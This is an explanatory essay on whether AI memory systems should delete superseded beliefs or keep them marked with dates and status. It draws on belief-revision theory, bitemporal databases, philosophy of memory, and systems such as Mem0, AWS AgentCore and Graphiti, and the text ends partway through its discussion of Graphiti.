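# Whether AI systems should delete superseded beliefs or keep them marked as outdated

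## What a superseded belief is and where an AI system holds it

An AI system that works with the same people or files for months has to store what it learns. A superseded belief is a stored entry that the system held true but has since replaced with another. The entry may be outdated because the world changed, as when a user moves house or a supplier changes its prices, or it may have been wrong from the start, as when it came from a document that contained a mistake. The system's designer must decide whether the system erases the old entry or keeps it marked as superseded.

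"Belief" is a technical term in this field and implies nothing about an inner life. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants notice that their memories are outdated. It uses "belief" to mean the assistant's best understanding of some attribute of a user, such as home city or health, given the conversation so far.

Suppose an assistant stores the home city of a user, Mara, on a single line and overwrites it with each new value. On 5 January, it is told that Mara has lived in Boston since 1 January. On 1 March, it is told that she moved to Austin on 1 February. On 20 March, it is told that Austin was a mistake and that she moved to Dallas on that date. By 1 April, the line reads "Dallas", and the assistant has no record of the earlier entries or any of the dates she moved.

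| Question asked on 1 April | Correct answer | Answerable after overwriting? |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Mara live now? | Dallas | Yes |
| Where did she live in mid-January? | Boston | No |
| Where did the system believe she lived on 15 February? | Boston | No |
| Where did the system believe she lived on 10 March? | Austin | No |

"Boston" is the right answer both to where Mara lived in mid-January and to where the system listed her as living on 15 February. By the second date she had been in Dallas for two weeks, but nobody had told the system.

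In most conversations, only Mara's current home matters; if she wants a dentist, she wants one in Dallas. The other losses are still real, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, measured one of them on 100 constructed cases in which new information displaces an old memory. A method that had a language model rewrite memories in place correctly answered every question about the present but only 42% of the questions about the past. Methods that kept the old records answered 95% to 100% of the questions about the past correctly. Each case held six earlier memories, far fewer than a real store, so the results confirm that this loss can happen but give little indication of how often a real user would run into it.

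### Update and revision

By 1 April, Boston and Austin are both superseded, but in different senses. Boston was true until 1 February and is still the right answer to a question about January, whereas Austin was never true.

The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave the two cases separate names in 1991. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) defines an update as a change that brings stored knowledge into line with a world that has changed, such as a database instruction to raise an employee's salary by 5%. A revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. The news of 1 March calls for an update. The news of 20 March calls for a revision, because somebody had noticed a mistake and nothing about Mara had changed that day.

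Real messages often mix the two. The system learned of the move a month late, so on 1 March it also had to correct what it believed about February. The revision on 20 March replaced only the city and left the date of the move unchanged.

Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set of rules could govern every change of belief. The standard rules at the time were the AGM postulates, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson had published in 1985. One postulate requires that the new fact follow from the revised body of knowledge. Katsuno and Mendelzon held that the postulates needed drastic changes to describe updates.

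The same message can support different conclusions depending on whether it reports a change in the world or corrects the system's picture of an unchanged one. Suppose someone answers the phone at a flat in Boston, so the system knows that Mara, her brother Leo, or both are there. Then it receives the message "Mara is not in the flat". If nobody has moved since the call, Leo must be at home. If Mara has just walked out, the system can't tell whether Leo is there, since Mara may have been the one who answered. Revision, which fits the first case, discards the situations that conflict with the message and keeps the rest. Update, which fits the second, removes Mara from each possible situation (only Mara in, only Leo in, both in) and keeps all the results, one of which is an empty flat. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) treats this case-by-case procedure as the distinctive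 feature of update.

A belief can also be removed without being replaced. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists three basic operations: expansion, which adds a belief; revision, which adds one and removes whatever conflicts with it; and contraction, which only removes. If Mara's employer had simply withdrawn the Austin report on 20 March, the system should have stopped holding that she lives in Austin without concluding that she lives somewhere else. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) likewise describes contraction as removing a belief "without asserting its negation".

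This theory concerns which statements a system treats as true and doesn't settle whether to erase the rest. A system that keeps "Austin" but marks it "withdrawn" has given up the belief as fully as one that erases the word, provided the mark stops the system from treating the entry as true. The distinction is old in AI. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system recorded the reasons for each conclusion and, when a reason failed, relabelled the conclusions that rested on it. Wang and colleagues, who state the principle as "retraction is not deletion", place their own memory system in that tradition.

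Writers on AI memory do not all use these words the same way. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps), uses "update" for adding an independent observation and "revision" for replacing any record that new evidence contradicts or supersedes. That usage puts Boston and Austin in one category, while Katsuno and Mendelzon's usage keeps them apart. The difference matters when someone asks for a list of the cities Mara has lived in, because a system that treats all superseded beliefs alike will wrongly include Austin.

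### Valid time and record time

Long before language models existed, database designers solved this problem by storing two kinds of date. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as "the time when the fact is true in the modeled reality". For Mara's life in Boston, that is 1 January to 1 February. Record time, which the glossary calls transaction time, is the period during which the system holds the fact as its belief. The belief that Mara currently lives in Boston has a record time of 5 January to 1 March. The two periods begin and end on different days, and nobody could work out one from the other.

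The Austin belief has a record time, 1 March to 20 March, but no valid time, because the correction withdrew the whole period the system had assigned to it. Two sets of dates therefore let a system distinguish an outdated belief from one that was always false, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as one of its reasons for storing both. The guide adds that most short-lived agents don't need both sets and can simply give older memories less weight.

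Valid times and record times also follow different rules. Valid times usually come from the user, can be in the future (Mara may announce a move for next June), and can be corrected. The system generates record times, which cannot be in the future. Nobody may change a past record time, because a later correction doesn't change what the system held on 10 March.

The store needs both kinds of date to answer all four questions. With valid times only, it can place Mara in Boston in January and in Dallas now, but it has no record of Austin or of the system's ignorance during February. With record times only, it can reproduce what the system believed on any day, but anyone who took those dates as the dates Mara lived in each city would wrongly put her in Boston for the whole of February. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a retrieval system built on an ordinary database, calls record time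 "belief time" and explains that it "reconstructs a past answer rather than a past world". An organisation that has to explain why it posted a letter to Boston on 15 February needs to know where the system believed Mara lived that day.

Many memory systems store neither period, only a timestamp of when each entry arrived. A timestamp of 5 January does not show when Mara started or stopped living in Boston. *Time and Space* (2026) makes this criticism of Generative Agents, a 2023 system whose simulated characters retrieved memories by recency, importance and relevance. Trusting the newest entry does not help either. If Mara mentions on 1 April that she lived in Chicago as a student, the newest entry about her home is Chicago.

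*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) gives each version of a memory a start and an end for both kinds of time. Each period includes its start but not its end, so if Mara's time in Boston ends on 1 February and her time in Dallas starts that day, the records never show her living in both cities at once. An empty end date means the period is still running.

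### Weights, context window and memory store

So far the example has assumed that a belief sits in a record that someone can find and change. That is true of only one of the three places where a system built on a language model can keep a belief. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists these places as the model's parameters, its working memory and external storage. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training sets. The working memory is the context window, the text available to the model while it produces an answer. The external storage is the memory store, a database or set of files outside the model.

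Superseded beliefs are easy to handle in a memory store because each record has an address, so a program can delete it, change it or attach a status to it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes how such a store affects an answer. A search uses the current question to retrieve entries from the store, the system adds them to the current input, and the model produces an answer from the combined text, with its weights unchanged. An entry that the search doesn't retrieve therefore has no influence on the answer, even though it is still stored.

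In the context window, deleting a belief means leaving it out of the next prompt, and tagging it means adding words, such as "Boston (until 1 February)". An ordinary chat does neither, so Mara's January message stays where it was, the correction appears further down, and the model has to work out which one is current. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that the context window offers little control. Text in it carries no source or authority unless someone writes one in. Old text can also drop out because the window is full, without anyone having decided that it was wrong.

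Superseded beliefs are hardest to delete or mark as outdated when they are in a model's weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which there is no practical way to locate in the weights. The survey also calls methods for removing facts from weights immature and notes that adding facts takes further training, which is why most deployed agents keep personal facts in stores that people can inspect. *Learning to Remember* (2026) also describes memory inside the model as often less transparent and harder to edit safely. Ding and colleagues add that weights have no place for a tombstone, the marker that a database leaves where a deleted record used to be. Knowledge editing can change a particular fact without retraining the whole model, but weights have no status tags like those in a database. The nearest equivalent is to train the model on an additional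 fact, such as that Mara lived in Boston until February.

Some designers put users' facts into weights anyway, because text memory requires extra processing on every turn. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that this works well for recent material, but that the trained model loses facts as they age and cannot detect when a fact was never recorded. It proposes generating an answer from the weights and then checking it against a text store.

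An AI system can also hold the same belief in several places. If Mara were a senator, a model trained last year might have learned that she lives in Boston, and erasing "Boston" from the store would not remove that belief from the model's weights. A stored note that she left Boston on 1 February would at least give the model information that contradicts it.

### Overwriting, deleting, tagging and archiving

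A designer can handle a superseded belief in a memory store in four ways. Overwriting replaces the old value with the new one, as when "Dallas" replaces "Austin". Deleting removes the record, whether or not a new one takes its place. Tagging leaves the record where it is and adds a status, such as current, superseded, expired or in dispute, usually with dates. Archiving keeps the record but moves it out of the collection that ordinary searches cover, so the system retrieves it only for questions about the past or deliberate inspection.

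Command names in real systems don't reliably show which of these happens. Niksarli and Baheti's store has a delete command that ends a record's valid time and record time but physically removes nothing. The store also combines tagging with archiving. A label marks the current version of each memory, one search index covers only the labelled versions, and another covers the whole history. When Dallas replaces Austin, Austin loses the label and ordinary searches no longer return it.

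Some systems fade memories, ranking them lower as they get older or go unused. Ding and colleagues observe that a faded record is still present and that the right query will still retrieve it. Fading also depends on age or use rather than truth, so a home address from ten years ago may fade even if it is still correct.

A tag has an effect only if some part of the system reads it. In Wang and colleagues' system, the search uses tags to rank memories. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the score of a memory tagged active and 0.04 to one tagged as needing verification, and it subtracts 0.10 from one tagged historical-only and 0.22 from one tagged superseded. A superseded memory ranks lower but isn't excluded, so it can still reach the model if it matches the question closely enough, and the model must then read the tag too.

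An AI system may also hold suggestions and assumptions based on a superseded belief. Wang and colleagues describe a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions based on the Sydney record also need review. To find them, the system needs provenance, a record of where each belief came from and what it led to. If the assistant drew up a list of Austin dentists for Mara on 12 March, removing "Austin" from her profile on 20 March does not change the list.

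### Three positions

Some designers would delete superseded beliefs so that they cannot affect the system's answers. Others would keep them in the working store, arguing that dates and status tags let the system distinguish what is true now from what was true or believed before. A third group would archive them, keeping them out of the model's input until a question requires them.

Real systems do not always fit one position. Deletion is often just the default. Niksarli and Baheti note that standard vector stores, which are databases that find text by similarity of meaning, replace the old entry when a new one comes in. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several systems that keep more. APEX-MEM only adds records and sorts out the changes when a question arrives, while TOKI resolves contradictions but keeps the overridden facts in audit records.

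The positions differ on five points. The first is accuracy about the present, in particular whether a visible "Boston" makes a model more likely to send Mara's parcel there. The second is the consequences of a wrong decision by the resolver, the component that decides which beliefs are still current. Mara's case is easy for a resolver because someone announces each change. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland but never says that the Seattle address has lapsed. The third is questions about the past, whose importance varies greatly between a shopping assistant and a medical record. The fourth is mistaken corrections. The user who reports Dallas on 20 March may be wrong, and a system that has erased Austin cannot restore it. The fifth is the conflict between audit and erasure. An auditor may need to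 know that the system believed Austin was current on 10 March, but Mara may have asked the company to erase every address it ever held for her.

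## The case for deleting old beliefs

Supporters of deletion hold that a system's memory should contain only what the system now takes to be true. If Mara has lived in three cities and now lives in Dallas, the store should list only Dallas. An assistant with no other address on file can't send her parcel to an old one, and no model has to work out which city is current. Philosophers defended a similar view of human minds decades before language models had memory stores, and engineers came to it later for their own practical reasons.

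### Clutter and forgotten grounds

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) that people should not believe everything that follows from what they already believe, because the mind is finite. Filling memory with logical consequences would waste time and leave no room for anything else. His book *Change in View* (1986) states this as the principle of clutter avoidance, that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". The principle covers only explicit beliefs, the ones a person stores. Most people believe implicitly that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, but that belief takes up no room because they can work it out on demand.

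Applying the principle to an old address requires a test for what counts as trivial. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) examines the most exact test available, from the philosopher Jane Friedman. A subject is "junk" for a person at a given time if having beliefs about it would serve none of that person's interests, and people must not have beliefs about junk. By this test, Mara's old address in Boston is junk for an assistant that only orders her parcels, but not for one that helps with her tax return.

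Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reject the principle of clutter avoidance as a rule about belief. Suppose someone believes that it will rain, and that her neighbour will carry an umbrella if it does. On a walk, she happens to think of the question of whether the neighbour will carry one. She has no interest in the answer, but it is obvious, and nobody could fault her for reaching it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues also read the principle as a rule about forming beliefs, because a rule against having useless ones would demand too much. This reading weakens the argument from clutter avoidance to deletion, because the principle would then bar an assistant from recording trivia without requiring it to delete entries already in its store.

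Harman also argued that people generally can't remember their original justifications for their beliefs and shouldn't try, since the effort would fill their minds with information they don't need. Feldman (1989), in a review of *Change in View*, explains this claim by contrasting two theories. A foundations theory requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to drop any belief that has lost its justification. Because people generally can't remember those justifications, the theory would have them abandon most of what they believe. Harman preferred a coherence theory, under which people give up a belief only when they come to think that the reasons for it were bad.

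Feldman replied that Harman had overlooked a way to justify a belief whose source has been forgotten. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he did know that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He argued that those facts were enough to justify the belief. A belief that next Sunday will be sunny, with no forecast and no such track record to support it, would be unjustified. Similarly, how far to trust a memory entry that has lost its source depends on how reliable entries of that kind have been.

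It is doubtful how much of this applies to machines. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, points out that Harman often argues that one of two methods must be the rational one because the other is too hard. A database can easily record where a belief came from, even though a person finds this hard. Jon Doyle, whose truth maintenance system kept such records, made a similar point against Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of the AGM theory. Gärdenfors had claimed that tracking the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

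Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, replied that Gärdenfors had not analysed the resources required. When each belief rests only on the presence of other beliefs, the time needed to update them grows at worst with the cube of their number. The method Gärdenfors favoured could take exponential time. Doyle added that a system can record its reasons without having to consult them at every change. For a language model, context window space is scarcer than disk space, so clutter is a stronger argument against showing the model old beliefs than against storing them.

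### Time-slice rationality

Harman's argument depends on the limits of human memory, but a more radical view would excuse forgetting even in a mind without those limits. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that what people ought to believe at a given moment does not depend directly on what they believed at any other moment. Past beliefs matter only through their traces in a person's present state. On this view, a person's own earlier opinions count as evidence in the same way as other people's opinions.

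Hedden's main target is conditionalization, the standard rule for changing degrees of belief. Under this rule, a person who learns E should become as confident in H as she previously was on the supposition that E was true. Hedden tests the rule on a story by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. Anyone who comes by sea loses the memory of it on arrival and acquires a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who comes by the mountains is certain of her route on the way, but once inside she should be only 50% confident, because her memory would seem the same either way. Conditionalization doesn't allow this drop, since she has learned nothing new about her route. It would also require a man to stay certain of what he had for breakfast long after he has forgotten it.

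Defenders of conditionalization reply that breaking it costs money. Take someone who is 75% confident of H on the supposition of E, but will be only 65% confident of H after learning E. A bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that each look fair to her at the time but together lose her $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares her earlier and later selves to two prisoners who each choose rationally but end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Neither prisoner is irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to judge two stages of one person differently.

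If Hedden is right, a system that in March deleted its record of Mara living in Boston makes no error in April by having no opinion about where she lived in January. This answers an objection to deletion, but it gives no reason to delete. If the system still has the dated record in April, that record is part of its present evidence, and on Hedden's view the system should take it into account.

The main reply to the time-slice view is that it excuses too much. Sarah Moss, who also defended the view in 2015, described a "general movement" against rules that link beliefs at different times. Jennifer Carr resists that movement in *Don't Stop Believing*. She describes a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, involuntarily loses every trace of it, and stays as confident as before. His beliefs may fit the evidence he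 has at each moment, so he isn't irrational on the time-slice view, yet discarding evidence is a textbook case of irrationality. Carr also borrows a comparison from Wolfgang Schwarz. Anyone who built a robot to gather information would program it to change its beliefs only in response to new evidence, because a robot that loses nothing ends up with more information.

Carr discusses one kind of loss that might be worth accepting. Suppose someone could replace all her opinions on a topic with those of a colleague who knows more about it. She would lose the few things that only she knew, but the expected accuracy of her beliefs would rise. Carr leaves open whether rationality permits the swap. Deleting beliefs from a memory store needs a similar defence. Losing the information about Boston has to bring some benefit, such as more reliable answers about Dallas, and experiments are needed to find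 out whether it does.

### What the AGM theory leaves behind

The AGM theory gives an exact account of rational belief change in which the past plays no part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out its elements. A belief set, K, contains every sentence the agent is committed to, including everything that follows logically from the others. The theory writes contraction by a sentence p as K ÷ p, expansion as K + p and revision as K \* p. Contraction must remove as little as possible besides p, and the Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

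K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, in other words, an agent first gives up not-p and then adds p.

Suppose that on 20 March, before Mara's employer sends the correction, the assistant holds three sentences: Mara lives in Austin, Mara has only one home city, and Mara is allergic to penicillin. The new sentence is "Mara lives in Dallas".

| Step | Sentences held afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Lives in Austin; has only one home city; allergic to penicillin |
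| Contract by "Mara does not live in Dallas" | Has only one home city; allergic to penicillin |
| Add "Mara lives in Dallas" | Lives in Dallas; has only one home city; allergic to penicillin |

"Mara does not live in Dallas" was never on the list, but it follows from the first two sentences together, so one of them has to go. Logic doesn't settle which. Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank their beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, meaning roughly how useful each one is for inquiry and deliberation. General rules usually rank above single facts, so the rule about one home city stays and Austin goes. The allergy plays no part in the conflict, and the requirement to change as little as possible protects it. (The table lists only the sentences that generate the belief set. Logicians call such a list a belief base.)

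Nothing in the last row shows that the assistant ever believed Mara lived in Austin. The three sentences imply that she doesn't live there, but they equally imply that she doesn't live in Chicago. If the assistant had started with Boston instead of Austin, it would have ended with the same three sentences, so nobody could work out the original belief from the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory has no explicit representation of time. A change of belief is a function that takes a belief set and a new sentence and returns another belief set.

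Supporters of deletion can fairly take from the theory that an agent can revise its beliefs rationally without any record of its earlier ones. It would be a stretch to count the theory's founders as supporters, though, since the theory does not specify what a system does with its files. The founders' guiding idea was also that an agent should lose as little information as possible because, as Doyle explains, information is hard to acquire.

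One of the theory's rules, the recovery postulate, seems to make deletion reversible. It requires an agent who gives up a belief and then adds it back to regain every belief lost with it, or in symbols K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. This seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and later believes it again, but it is the most debated rule in the field. In one of the encyclopedia's counterexamples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should accept only that she had a child, but recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter.

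The problem is that sentences that survive the contraction can bring back a belief the assistant gave up. Suppose the assistant believes that Mara lives in Austin, and so in Texas, and then gives up the belief that she lives in Texas. It must also give up the belief that she lives in Austin, since that implies she lives in Texas. But to satisfy recovery, the belief set must keep the sentence "if Mara lives in Texas, she lives in Austin", which followed from the old belief and looks harmless without it. If someone later mentions that Mara does live in Texas, the assistant will conclude again that she lives in Austin, even though she actually lives in Dallas.

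Recovery does not generally hold for belief bases, and a memory store is much more like a belief base than like a set containing every logical consequence. If the store held only "Mara lives in Austin", deleting that entry would leave no conditional sentence behind, so learning later that Mara lives in Texas would not bring it back. The drawback is that deletion is final. If the Austin entry turns out to have been right, adding it back restores only that sentence, not the list of dentists or the notes on her commute that the system deleted with it.

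### Deletion in working systems

Prateek Chhikara and colleagues built deletion into *Mem0* (2025), a long-term memory system for AI agents. *Choosing How to Remember* (2026), which describes it alongside several rivals, divides its work into extraction and update. With the search that connects them, the 2025 design handles Mara's correction in three steps:

1. A language model reads the new messages and extracts the facts worth storing, here "Mara lives in Dallas".
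2. The system searches the store for memories with a similar meaning and finds "Mara lives in Austin".
3. The model compares the new fact with those memories and chooses an instruction. ADD stores the fact as a new memory, UPDATE rewrites an existing memory, DELETE removes one, and NOOP ("no operation") changes nothing.

UPDATE is the right choice here, since it replaces Austin with Dallas. ADD would leave Mara with two home cities, NOOP would lose the correction, and DELETE alone would leave her with no home city. The procedure resembles an AGM revision, except that a model decides which memories conflict by reading a few short sentences. The model also receives only the memories that the search has found, so the list of Austin dentists stays in the store if it isn't similar enough to "Mara lives in Dallas" for the search to find it. Mem0's developers moved away from this design in 2026,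 but it is still a clear example of leaving deletion to a model's judgement.

Companies that run agents for months have more mundane reasons to delete old memories. *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business to the memory in its agent-building service, describes a customer support agent that brought up a billing dispute as though it were still open, four months after it had ended. Another agent kept repeating outdated advice on deploying software because its memory still held operating instructions that newer ones had replaced.

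AWS's remedy is a job that runs every night. It first deletes memories older than a fixed limit, 90 days by default, which would have removed the billing dispute in time. It then scores the rest:

score = 0.4 × e^(−0.027c) + 0.35 × e^(−0.027a) + 0.25 × min(n/50, 1)

Here c is the number of days since the system created the memory, a is the number of days since an agent last retrieved it, and n is how many times agents have retrieved it. The system sends memories that score below 0.3 to a language model in batches of ten, and the model merges related ones into a single summary. The system then deletes the originals. For an agent with 1,000 memories, AWS estimates the model's share of the cost at one or two cents a night.

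The formula doesn't measure whether a memory is still true. An 80-day-old runbook that has been superseded, but that the agent consulted yesterday for the fiftieth time, scores 0.64 and is kept. Mara's penicillin allergy, which she mentioned once and nobody has needed since, falls below 0.3 in about five weeks. The fixed limit doesn't reliably help with the runbook either, because AWS suggests considering no limit for learned procedures, the type of memory a runbook most resembles, and advises operators to check that they are still valid. Only the merging step takes content into account, since the model is prompted to remove outdated information. AWS acknowledges that merging loses detail, and for high-stakes uses it recommends archiving the originals in cold storage.

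AWS recommends checking for excessive pruning by asking the agent the same questions before and after the nightly job and having a model score the answers. This check only catches losses that the questions cover, so a team that doesn't ask about allergies won't notice if the job deletes a record of one.

AWS gives no figures for how often old memories cause trouble, and a status tag reading "resolved" might have prevented the billing error just as well. The evidence is better for memories that are irrelevant rather than outdated. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models an average of ten stored facts about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the facts came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and they intruded on the median model's answers 53% of the time. In another 200 cases, which tested for sycophancy (siding with the user against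 the evidence), the user's stored opinions or traits distorted the median model's answers 97% of the time.

These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases likely to make models fail. They also didn't set out to test superseded facts. Still, their results are the closest that engineering research comes to supporting Harman's worry about clutter. The main test put every stored fact into the prompt, so the results favour keeping irrelevant memories out of the context window, which either deletion or an archive would do.

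### What supporters of deletion concede

Deletion works only as well as the method for deciding which beliefs are outdated. The AGM theory doesn't address this problem. It requires an agent to accept every new sentence (the success postulate), so a false report about Dallas would displace a correct belief about Austin as easily as a true report would displace a mistaken one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, and other theories let agents reject some inputs. Mem0's 2025 design relies on a language model's reading of a few sentences, and AWS's score relies on age and use. A supporter of deletion has to show that such methods remove enough outdated beliefs to make up for the true ones they delete, which the system can't recover without another copy.

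Supporters of deletion also have to concede that it loses information about the past. A store that contains only the current entry, "Dallas", can't answer questions about earlier ones, and Hedden's argument excuses that ignorance but doesn't reduce it. Supporters can reply that many assistants rarely face such questions. This is a good reply for a bot that handles support tickets but a much weaker one for a legal adviser. AWS's suggested settings reflect this difference. An unused memory becomes a candidate for pruning after about 7 days in a real-time support bot and about 180 days in a legal or compliance adviser, because precedents stay relevant for months.

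## The case for keeping old beliefs with dates and status

Supporters of keeping old beliefs argue that a system can stop relying on an entry without losing it. If the assistant marks Austin as superseded instead of deleting it, it keeps the entry in case the employer's correction turns out to be wrong or someone asks what the assistant believed in March. AI researchers built programs on this principle in the 1970s. Zep and Mem0, which sell memory for AI agents, now follow it too.

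### Beliefs that are IN or OUT

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stored each belief with its justifications, which record what the belief rests on. A justification can require some beliefs to be IN (currently accepted) and others to be OUT (not currently accepted). The program labels a belief IN if at least one of its justifications holds and OUT if none does. An OUT belief stays in memory with its justifications, so the program can label it IN again if one of them later holds.

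Suppose the assistant stores its beliefs about Mara in this form. On 2 April, her employer withdraws the 20 March correction, saying it concerned a different employee.

| Belief | Condition for being IN | 15 March | 20 March | 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer reported a move to Austin | Taken as given | IN | IN | IN |
| The employer's correction stands | Taken as given until withdrawn | OUT | IN | OUT |
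| Mara lives in Austin | The report is IN and the correction is OUT | IN | OUT | IN |
| Mara lives in Dallas | The correction is IN | Not yet stored | IN | OUT |
| Dentists in Austin are convenient for Mara | "Mara lives in Austin" is IN | IN | OUT | IN |

The withdrawal directly changes one belief's label, and the program then checks the beliefs that depend on that one. Nobody has to enter Austin again or rebuild the list of dentists, which would be necessary if they had been deleted.

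When a system marks the belief that Mara lives in Austin as OUT, it stops holding that belief without concluding that it is false. This kind of change is called a contraction.

However, the labels describe only the present. Austin is IN again on 2 April, as it was on 15 March, and the table's last column doesn't show that the assistant held the Dallas belief for almost two weeks. The store needs dates to make that history recoverable.

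### Four rows for three cities

A store with two time axes gives every entry a valid interval and a record interval, each of which includes its first day but not its last. Without the withdrawal of 2 April, Mara's history takes four rows:

| Home | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 January | No end date | 5 January | 1 March |
| Boston | 1 January | 1 February | 1 March | No end date |
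| Austin | 1 February | No end date | 1 March | 20 March |
| Dallas | 1 February | No end date | 20 March | No end date |

Boston appears twice because the news of 1 March changed what the assistant believed about Boston. Until then, it believed that Mara had moved there on 1 January and still lived there, but afterwards it believed that she had left on 1 February. The database therefore ends the record interval of the open-ended Boston row and adds two rows, one for Boston with its new end date and one for Austin. On 20 March, it ends Austin's record interval and adds a row for Dallas. The database never changes anything in an existing row except the end of the record interval, so it keeps every belief it has recorded.

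A query names two dates. The first, v, is the day in Mara's life that the question is about. The second, r, is the day whose beliefs the database should consult. The query returns every row that meets this condition:

valid from ≤ v < valid until, and recorded from ≤ r < recorded until

A missing end date counts as later than any other date. Niksarli and Baheti use the same condition when their store searches the past. The four questions about Mara then become four queries:

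| Question asked on 1 April | v | r | Rows on record on day r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Mara live now? | 1 April | 1 April | Boston until 1 February; Dallas | Dallas |
| Where did she live in mid-January? | 15 January | 1 April | Boston until 1 February; Dallas | Boston |
| Where did the system believe she lived on 15 February? | 15 February | 15 February | Boston with no end date | Boston |
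| Where did the system believe she lived on 10 March? | 10 March | 10 March | Boston until 1 February; Austin | Austin |

With v set to 15 February and r to 1 April, the answer is Dallas, where Mara was that day as far as anyone now knows. With r set to 10 March instead, the answer is Austin, which is what the assistant would have said on 10 March if asked where Mara was in mid-February. The same table also gives a correct list of the cities where Mara has lived. The list leaves out Austin because only the rows for Boston until 1 February and for Dallas are on record on 1 April.

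### How Graphiti retires an old fact

In this example, somebody has already turned each message into a row with the right dates. An assistant has to extract the facts and dates itself from ordinary conversation. Graphiti, Zep's open-source library, uses language models to do this. It stores them in a knowledge graph, in which points represent people, places and things, and a link between two points represents a fact, such as "Mara lives in Boston".

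Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how the library handles new information. For the message of 1 March, the steps are these:

1. Graphiti stores the message itself, so that anyone can trace a fact back to its source.
2. A language model extracts the new fact, "Mara lives in Austin", and its start date, 1 February. If the message gives only a relative date, such as "last month", the model works out the date from the message's timestamp.
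3. Graphiti searches the graph for related facts and finds "Mara lives in Boston".
4. A language model judges which of those facts the new one contradicts. The prompt in Zep's source code supplies a numbered list of candidates and asks for the numbers of the contradicted ones.
5. If the two facts overlap in time, Graphiti ends the old fact's valid interval where the new fact's begins. Boston now ends on 1 February.

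Graphiti also records when it retired the Boston fact, so the fact has four dates: valid from 1 January, valid until 1 February, created on 5 January and expired on 1 March. This single record holds the same information as both Boston rows in the table, because the expiry date shows that the assistant didn't learn of the move until March.

Messages don't always arrive in the order of the events they describe. In an example from Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs*, Josh mentions in September 2024 that he divorced Jane the month before, and then that he married her in August 2005. A rule that always favored the latest message would record them as still married. Graphiti compares the dates of the events and marks the marriage as outdated because it came before the divorce. By the same reasoning, a later remark that Mara lived in Chicago as a student would not replace Dallas as her current home.

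Corrections are harder to represent than moves. On 20 March, the employer reports that Mara has lived in Dallas since 1 February. Applied literally, the rule in the last step gives Austin a valid interval that starts and ends on 1 February. If intervals exclude their last day, this one contains no days, which is correct because Mara never lived in Austin.

That result depends on the employer giving the date of the move. Zep's *Facts* explains that a plain present-tense statement becomes valid on the date of its message, so "Bob works at Acme", sent on 15 May, produces a fact that begins on 15 May. If the employer had written only "Mara lives in Dallas, not Austin", the store would have dated Dallas from 20 March and wrongly recorded Austin as her home from 1 February until then.

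The same default affects facts that nobody disputes. In an example from Graphiti's documentation, an article dated 1 January 2023 describes Alice as the chief executive of Acme, and Graphiti records the fact as starting that day. Alice may have held the post for years, but a search for Acme's chief executive in 2022 wouldn't find her. *Facts* warns that Zep infers the dates and that they do not make a fact true.

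Graphiti doesn't keep everything either. In an example from *Beyond Static Graphs*, a user named John says he bought an iPhone in July, then corrects the date to August. Graphiti replaces the July date on the existing fact. The original message still contains "July", but the fact no longer shows that the system ever held that date. A strict two-axis store would instead keep the July row and add one for August.

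Graphiti can also misjudge whether a new fact contradicts an old one. In another of the documentation's examples, Sarah is a vice-president at TechCo, and a later message reports that she joined Acme as its chief executive in January 2024. Graphiti ends her TechCo job that month, although the message doesn't mention TechCo. The inference is probably right, but people sometimes hold two jobs. If it is wrong, someone can remove the end date, because the TechCo fact is still in the graph.

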